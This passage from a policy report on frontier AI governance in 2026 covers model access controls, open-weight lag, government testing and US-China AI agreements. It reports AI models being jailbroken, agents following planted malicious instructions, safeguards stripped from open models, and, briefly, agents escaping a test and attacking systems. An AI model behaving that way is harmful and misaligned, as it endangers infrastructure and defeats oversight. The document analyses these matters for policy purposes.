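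California's S.B. 53 deals directly with frontier risks, but it has been in force only since January 2026. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues think it is still unclear what counts as a violation, and the vague language in many frameworks will make violations hard to prove. The fine is also small for companies that spend billions of dollars a year.

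The law may even encourage companies to promise less, since their lawyers have an obvious reason to cut any promise that a court might enforce. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, but Stelling and colleagues scored the company's older voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. One company's documents are not enough to establish a trend.

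California's emergency services office is due to start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027. The summaries will be anonymous, so readers may be unable to match an incident to a company. If they include serious incidents that no developer had made public, they will be strong evidence that a legal duty reveals incidents that voluntary reporting misses. If they contain only incidents that were already public, the law will have added little in its first year. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence for judging either approach, which is still largely true.

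### Which duties the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for a duty to report serious incidents. Most of Lyons's objections do not apply to this duty, because officials would not have to certify a model as safe and a start-up with nothing to report would face little extra cost. California already requires such reports, and New York will from January 2027, so a similar British rule is unlikely to drive developers away. A reporting duty would also cover incidents inside a company, which pre-release tests can miss.

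A duty to give testers access is harder to judge because nobody knows how developers would respond. The European Union already imposes binding safety duties on many of the same companies. If they keep releasing their best models there as quickly as elsewhere, Reynolds's warning will be less convincing. If they start withholding models from Europe because of those duties, the committee will have to explain why Britain, a smaller market, would fare better.

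Access to models would not protect anyone if nobody acted on the test results. Narayan said in September that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Better defences would help against models that British testing could not stop, including foreign open-weight ones, but they would take time to build. A power to delay a release could provide some of that time.

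The best evidence that such a power is needed would be a case in which AISI warned a developer that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer released it anyway. This could already have happened without the public knowing.

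## Who may test and use the strongest models

AISI lost its early access in September 2026 because of a White House request, which was part of a wider change. Until that year, companies mostly decided who could use their models. Once models could find software flaws better than most experts, the US government began to take part in those decisions, and access for testers and customers in other countries came to depend partly on it.

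### From staged release to trusted partners

In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it early with chosen partners, because it feared that people would use the model for propaganda. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Anthropic's handling of Mythos as a continuation of that practice. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and agencies so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI runs its own scheme for vetted security specialists.

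Executive Order 14409 gave the government a role in choosing "trusted partners" alongside the developer. In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Leicht writes that the government stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE.

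RUSI separates three groups that need access: governments, independent testers, and defenders who want to fix their own software. A tester may need the model for a few weeks with its safeguards switched off, while a bank needs a working product for as long as it has code to check. The phrase "trusted partner" doesn't distinguish between these needs, and RUSI calls it a political label used in place of a technical one. By contrast, the EU's AI Act sets out in published articles when its AI Office may demand information about a model or evaluate it.

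It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that nobody outside the process knew whether one could, that the EU declined to comment and that Britain did not reply. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a scheme that would cover only certain countries. In July, America's CAISI and Britain's AISI tested a Chinese model together, but two months later the White House wanted American agencies to test new American models before AISI saw them.

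### What the June directive did abroad

The export-control directive of 12 June cut off all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both American and foreign, and access was restored at different times for different users. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to a select group of American companies and agencies. Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 with the government. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days.

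Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying for a British exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Few organisations can have relied heavily on Fable 5, because it had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working, although the article describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing a tool they had built into their work. They were alarmed that Washington could do the same to a model they had used for years.

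Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, responded that Britain's security depended on its own AI capability. The government already had a £500 million fund for domestic developers, and a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a British frontier model, but independence would cost far more. The Oxford Martin School told Parliament that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. A British model trained on American-owned computers would still depend on decisions made in the United States.

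The directive caused a wider argument in India, Anthropic's second-largest market. The day before, Tata Consultancy Services had announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Anthropic's Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that Mohandas Pai, a prominent technology investor, called for a public fund of about $5 billion a year. The government's entire AI programme had a budget of about $1.25 billion. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. Others, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, argued that India should concentrate on applications, according to Outlook Business. That costs less, but the applications would still depend on an underlying model.

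Indian officials asked Washington to promise not to cut off access abruptly. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), a collection of press reports, records that the US gave an assurance on 25 June, around the time of a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. The next day, only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. In July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, said that India was still seeking to join Glasswing but "cannot wait for that process". According to Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026), the ministry was testing critical code with other models, which Krishnan rated at 60–70% of Mythos's ability. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer at the firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for the treatment allies get, or at least for published criteria,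 rather than accept access at Washington's discretion.

China lost no access, since Anthropic does not offer its models there. Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework already lists foreign export controls as a risk of AI, and the directive gave other countries a reason to see them as a risk too. RUSI expects this to help Chinese developers. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

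### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing partly because Britain might lose frontier models as a result. That could mean British customers not getting new products and AISI not seeing them early. Constantin reports that days earlier the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

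Companies have certainly kept AI products out of markets because of regulation:

- In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.
- Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users that same month but did not launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish data regulator had asked for more information.
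- Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU in 2024, citing competition law. They arrived about five months after the American launch.
- Meta decided in 2024 not to release its new image-reading Llama models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It continued to offer text-only versions.

These cases show that companies will delay or withhold a product even from a market much larger than Britain. But the disputes were about personal data and competition, and none involved a duty to let a government test a model for dangerous abilities. Three of the four ended within months, once the company had made changes or satisfied itself about the law.

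The closest comparison is the EU's AI Act, which has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its accompanying code of practice. Meta refused to sign but stayed in Europe. Anthropic was willing to offer the EU access to Mythos while the Act was in force. China is a less useful comparison. Leading American developers do not sell chatbots to the public there, but they exclude Chinese users for their own security reasons, so their absence can't be attributed to China's filing rules.

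Officials have better evidence for their fear about AISI. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company might also hesitate to show AISI an unfinished model if AISI's findings could reach an official with the power to fine the company, even one at another body. A statute could limit what AISI passes on, but the regulator would then decide without the best evidence.

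But Britain lost access in 2026 without having passed such a law, and in June the EU, which has binding rules, lost the same models on the same day. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI caused concern in Whitehall. A modest version of Reynolds's claim is therefore plausible: a law could delay some products by weeks or months and make developers more guarded with AISI. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that frontier developers would abandon Britain. However, Europe's experience is still short, because the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on these models until August 2026.

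### How far behind the open models are

All these arrangements concern models that a company can withhold. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the value of restricting an American model depends on how soon a Chinese open-weight model matches it.

CAISI measures this lag with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimates each model's ability from its results on many tasks, then finds when American models reached the same level. It converts the abilities to a points scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260 in its evaluation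 of the DeepSeek model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro is about two months behind the American frontier by DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind by CAISI's, which include results from some non-public tests. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

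Assessments of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, differed widely. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a shock in Silicon Valley. A week later, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed it well behind in hacking. On AISI's simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Under a rule that required government testing after a single success, it would have been tested before Moonshot published the weights.

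Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that gap. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, though neither completed the hardest network. The table shows the time between the American model's release and the Chinese model's. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this period ends in November, when Moonshot published the weights. The GLM-5.2 figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

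| Chinese model | Ability tested | American model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | Mythos 5 | 5 months |

AISI estimated in July that open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. American developers have also advanced, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has not caught up with their newest models. But an attacker does not need the newest model if an older one can already break into the target.

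### CAISI's evaluations and their critics

CAISI also tests how easily people can misuse Chinese models. Its first results came in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

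CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, were more mixed. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack the model's agents, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack and stated no malicious purpose, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

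The politics around this work are one reason for suspicion. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence". When the DeepSeek report came out, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments. As a result, readers get detailed accounts of Chinese models' faults and very little about unreleased American ones.

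The safeguard comparisons are also uneven. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers supply to customers. It acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might give different results. This method is better suited to learning what a criminal could do with the weights than to advising a business choosing between two online services.

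The measurements look more careful than Lutnick's summary of them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose its tests in advance, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup, and reported that the model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. AISI, which has no stake in American sales, put its name to the Kimi K3 results.

### Why China and India favour openness

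Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give weights away. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, which spreads it far beyond Moonshot's. This is especially useful to an industry that American export controls have left short of advanced chips.

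The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that the Chinese state has a publicly funded strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It compares open models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The committee also argues that much of China's progress comes from distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. According to The Decoder, the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The commercial and political explanations are compatible, since a state can support a practice that companies would choose anyway. The Huawei comparison is weaker in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without its maker's help, and no one in Beijing can switch it off.

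For India, that permanence is an advantage. Gupta reports that Indian companies were considering GLM-5.2 and Qwen after the directive because they could run them on Indian computers at lower cost and adapt them freely. A company that switches is unlikely to switch back soon, since it would have to test and certify everything again. The Bengaluru company Sarvam also makes open models, though they are far less capable than Fable 5. GCSP writes that India and much of the Global South judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. They would see a rule against open weights as one that keeps the best models under American control.

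### What a closed-only standard misses

The American framework for reviewing models excludes open ones. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said that a scheme built on voluntary co-operation "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Officials have considered other measures, such as making American hosts liable for security breaches, blacklisting Chinese developers, or advising against their models. These could keep a Chinese model out of an American bank's software but would do little to stop a criminal from downloading it.

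In June the government took Fable 5 off the market because a jailbreak might have unlocked its full hacking ability. Five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well at hacking as Mythos 5, Fable's restricted sister model, and needed no jailbreak. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Leicht points out that the administration accepted Fable's return because Anthropic showed that filters would block dangerous requests. That solution can't work for an open model, because whoever runs it can remove the filters.

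Tech Policy Press published an argument for reviewing open models, although the same fact leads some people to think that testing them is pointless. It describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer does not prove that the instructions would work, which is a good reason to have experts test such models. The test should measure what an open model can do once its safeguards are removed.

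Defenders of open release reply that restrictions also do harm. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in an earlier policy review that limits on publishing weights would make advanced models harder to scrutinise and slow research on safety and bias, and could push talent and investment to more permissive countries. And since the best open models are now mostly Chinese, an American or British ban on publishing weights would remove the alternatives to Chinese models such as Kimi but leave those models online. Despite its alarm, the House committee recommends building competitive American open models.

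*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes combining independent assessment, safeguards and public investment in resilience to make open release safer without restricting innovation. Leicht suggests research into removing dangerous abilities from a model so thoroughly that they are hard to train back in. If this worked, it would answer much of the security objection to open release, but it is still a research aim.

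The lag gives defenders some time. AISI treats it as advance notice of when an ability will become available without protections. A hospital that can use a restricted model in June has about five months to find and repair security flaws in its own systems before a similar open model appears. That makes the choice of trusted partners more important, because a hospital in Leeds or Chennai that is left off the list gets the tool at the same time as its attackers. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because no one can fix people's vulnerability to them in five months.

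## What the four governments have agreed

By early December 2026, all four governments had signed two broad declarations on AI, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in New Delhi in 2026. Neither declaration requires anyone to test a frontier model, report an incident or delay a release. All four countries have reasons to want promises from one another, because British and Indian customers lost access to American models in June 2026 after a decision in Washington, and no government can recall the models that Chinese companies have published.

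Smaller groups have made more practical arrangements. Britain and the United States belong to a network whose members test models together, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Four summits and who signed

The table shows which of the four governments signed the main texts of each summit. None of the texts is a treaty, so signing one does not legally bind a government.

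| Summit | Text | UK | US | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

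Rishi Sunak invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some Conservative politicians. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed at the summit that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They promised to study the risks together and to develop their own national policies, which could differ. China did not join the separate arrangement on testing models before release, which the British government announced on the second day.

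Ajey Lele, a researcher writing in the Indian publication The Wire, argues that the Bletchley conclusions were generic and mirrored positions governments had settled before the summit. This criticism is fair with regard to governments' duties, but the summit also started a series of meetings and a shared scientific report, both of which have outlasted Sunak's government.

The ministers' statement at Seoul was more specific. Its signatories, 27 countries and the EU, agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps a terrorist group make a chemical or biological weapon, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but that summit produced no common thresholds. China sent a representative to Seoul but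 did not sign, and its officials gave little public explanation. It may have held back partly because the leaders' session the day before had consisted mostly of American allies.

China and India were among the roughly 60 countries that signed the statement at the Paris summit, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign. The statement dealt mainly with wider access to AI, its energy use, its effects on work, and trust. These subjects suited India, whose prime minister co-chaired the summit, and China, which presents itself as a partner of developing countries.

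Britain and the United States refused for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, which Downing Street denied. Three days after the summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it a narrower remit centred on security, which fits the British explanation.

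Lele saw little sign that either country would behave differently in New Delhi. He expected India to judge the summit less by the legal force of its declaration than by how many governments and companies took part. By that measure it succeeded, because more than 80 countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India, endorsed the declaration. The United States signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

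The United States gave up little by signing the New Delhi Declaration, because its initiatives are voluntary. The declaration concerns access to computing power, skills, scientific research and economic growth. One initiative, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. On security, the signatories agreed mainly on the importance of understanding the subject better. All four governments were able to sign partly because the declaration barely addresses the catastrophic dangers they had acknowledged at Bletchley.

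Outside the summits, Britain and the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, but China and India did not. The convention is a treaty covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it binds only the states that ratify it. States may exempt their national security activities, and the convention sets no test for frontier models.

### What companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi

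Companies made the most detailed promises at any of the summits. At Seoul, 16 developers, later 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assess its models' risks before and during training and before release, to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below that point. If it could not keep a model below that point, it would not develop or release it. The companies also agreed to publish these plans by the Paris summit.

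A developer might decide that a model must never give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, then find in tests that a new model does. The developer can add filters and test again. If novices still get help, the commitments rule out a release. But the developer chose the threshold, designed the tests and judged the results, and it could have set the threshold higher. Governments could advise on the thresholds, but the commitments gave them no veto.

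The signatories included most leading American developers and three Chinese ones, but no Indian company. According to the studies of compliance, several signatories never published a plan.

The voluntary commitments that companies made in New Delhi reflect India's priorities as host. Leading American developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. This has some value for safety, because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Telugu. Neither commitment covers when a company should hold a model back.

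### The network of testing institutes

At the Seoul leaders' session, governments also agreed to link their new safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as co-ordinator. The change removed the word "safety" from the name, as earlier changes had for AISI and CAISI. The new name describes the network's work more accurately, since the members compare ways of measuring models and have no power over what developers do with the results.

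China and India remain outside the network. Neither was at the leaders' session that produced it. India's absence looks partly like a matter of timing, since it did not announce its own institute until two months after the San Francisco meeting. China's absence is more political, because members who share test questions on hacking or biology may not want a rival to see them.

The network has run three joint testing exercises:

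- In the pilot, which the members presented at San Francisco, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were missing from a document it had been given. The purpose was to find out where laboratories that thought they were running the same test were in fact doing different things.
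- The next exercise, led by Singapore, covered two open-weight models in ten languages. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked them. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automated grader was not equally reliable in every language.
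- In July 2025 the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. Because testing agents was so new, the members concentrated on problems with the tests themselves and did not try to rank the models.

Two governments cannot share a threshold until they can get the same score from the same model. These exercises addressed that more basic problem and did not measure how close any model was to a catastrophic ability. The network's July 2026 testing guide developed from this kind of work.

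The exercise on languages also shows how the network's membership limits its work. No institute from China or India helped to run the exercise, though it included Mandarin and Telugu, a language spoken by tens of millions of Indians. A translated prompt about violent crime can miss the slang, caste terms or local laws that make a real request dangerous. Indian testers would be better able to notice these omissions.

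### A shared report and a divided United Nations

Governments have found it easier to agree on a shared assessment of the evidence than on common rules. At Bletchley they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but independent researchers decide the content. The report assesses evidence and does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can support it more easily.

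All four countries took part in the first full edition, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second. The report still reaches readers that a Western government might not. In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited it to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China.

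The four governments at first co-operated at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly passed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop their AI capacity, both without a vote. In August 2025, again without a vote, it created two bodies that have no power to make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which governments and others exchange views, and the Assembly scheduled the first two for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

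That was not enough to keep American support. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach. The administration objects to the UN directing AI governance at all, and regards even an advisory panel as a step towards that. India has more to gain from the panel, which includes the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran. Britain has put most of its effort into AISI, the testing network and now the G20.

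China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing wants rules based on "broad consensus" rather than the views of a few countries. American officials avoided endorsing this even under Biden. China has an obvious interest in a forum where developing countries form the majority, but those countries can also reasonably complain that most of them have no seat in the testing network, though their hospitals and banks use the same models.

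In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. It would help countries co-ordinate their policies and give developing countries more access to AI. On the same day China published a plan for global AI governance, whose 13 actions The Wire describes as voluntary. The United States is very unlikely to join the organisation, since its administration voted against a UN panel. India faces a more awkward choice, because it shares the aim of wider access but wants to speak for the Global South itself. Britain's planned G20 compact would give all three countries another place to negotiate, without China as host.

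### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States and China have also talked directly, with long gaps between meetings. Their first government talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side published its own account, and they announced no joint statement, project or rule.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Geopolitechs gives a similar account. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, supported by the technology ministries, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese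 about restrictions on chips.

Geopolitechs views the result more favourably than Singer does, treating the meeting as a way to get started during a tense period. Both judgements can be right, because the talks gave officials a reason to meet again but no agreed subject to discuss.

Six months later, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that the United States and China had both affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries had confirmed at leader level that AI should not make such decisions by itself. Chinese scholars also treat it as a shared position, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

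The statement covers the decision to use a weapon but omits much of what leads up to it. An AI system could still analyse radar data and report incoming missiles to a president, who would then make the decision, perhaps within minutes and based on a false alarm. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems unrealistic and wants more detailed rules on assessing and controlling the risks. Neither government has announced any way to check what the other's systems do.

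### How Mythos restarted the talks

Formal discussions of AI risk then stopped until 2026. After Donald Trump returned to office, the two governments argued mostly about chips and computing power. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 turned their attention back to AI risk.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials at first suspected that Mythos was American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They later worried that American companies would own powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. By her account, China entered talks for much the same reason that Britain and India wanted access to Mythos.

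Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, and Trump sounded less certain when Fox News asked him about guardrails. He said that he and Xi had discussed them but that it was "a little hard" to agree on any while competing.

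The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on good practice to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This aim is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' practice of publishing their models' weights, and neither government said that the protocol would cover such releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the same month the two leaders held their third meeting of the year.

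Cai Cuihong, a Chinese expert at Fudan University, was willing for China and the United States to exchange testing methods and incident reports, but did not want China "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined. Cai also warned against using security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models. Singer argued that the United States should refuse any deal that eased export controls on chips in return for Chinese safety promises.

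### The September agreement

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they came about four months after it. On 20 September, during trade negotiations in New York, he proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) says the proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

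Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By "first" the ministry meant the first under the new mechanism, since the two sides had already met in Geneva. Including AI in the trade talks is practical because trade officials meet often and have other business to finish. But if the two countries fall out over tariffs, the people who are supposed to discuss AI safety may stop meeting.

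Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and both governments published lists of results. AI is the seventh item in the list that China's foreign ministry (2026) published as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold the next exchange in November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the same three points from the White House's fact sheet. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which the Chinese text lists separately from the AI commitments.

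The channel could be useful in a case like OpenAI's escaped agents. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and began attacking a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers would see a skilled intrusion from American servers and might reasonably take it for an attack by the American government. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, warned in May that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack by the other. With a channel, an American official could call Beijing, explain what had happened and pass on the technical details needed to block the agents.

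For that to work, the American official has to know about the incident, but no federal statute requires developers to report one. China would also have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had launched an attack might give the same one. The published terms do not resolve either problem. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

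CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it created as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The AI agreement also seems useful but limited. It gives officials a way to talk in a crisis, but neither government has promised to test a model or restrain a developer.

### What happened in Shenzhen

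In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two countries next to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews. The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Bessent said the sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to the report, when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he was also reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

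Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent announced a further agreement, on military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the last, neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

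The broadest of these promises would require a person to take part each time an AI system chose a target, while the narrowest would let a general approve an operation in the morning and leave AI to pick hundreds of targets by the evening. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Another reason for doubt is that, at an international summit in Spain in February 2026, both countries had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that about a third of the governments present supported.

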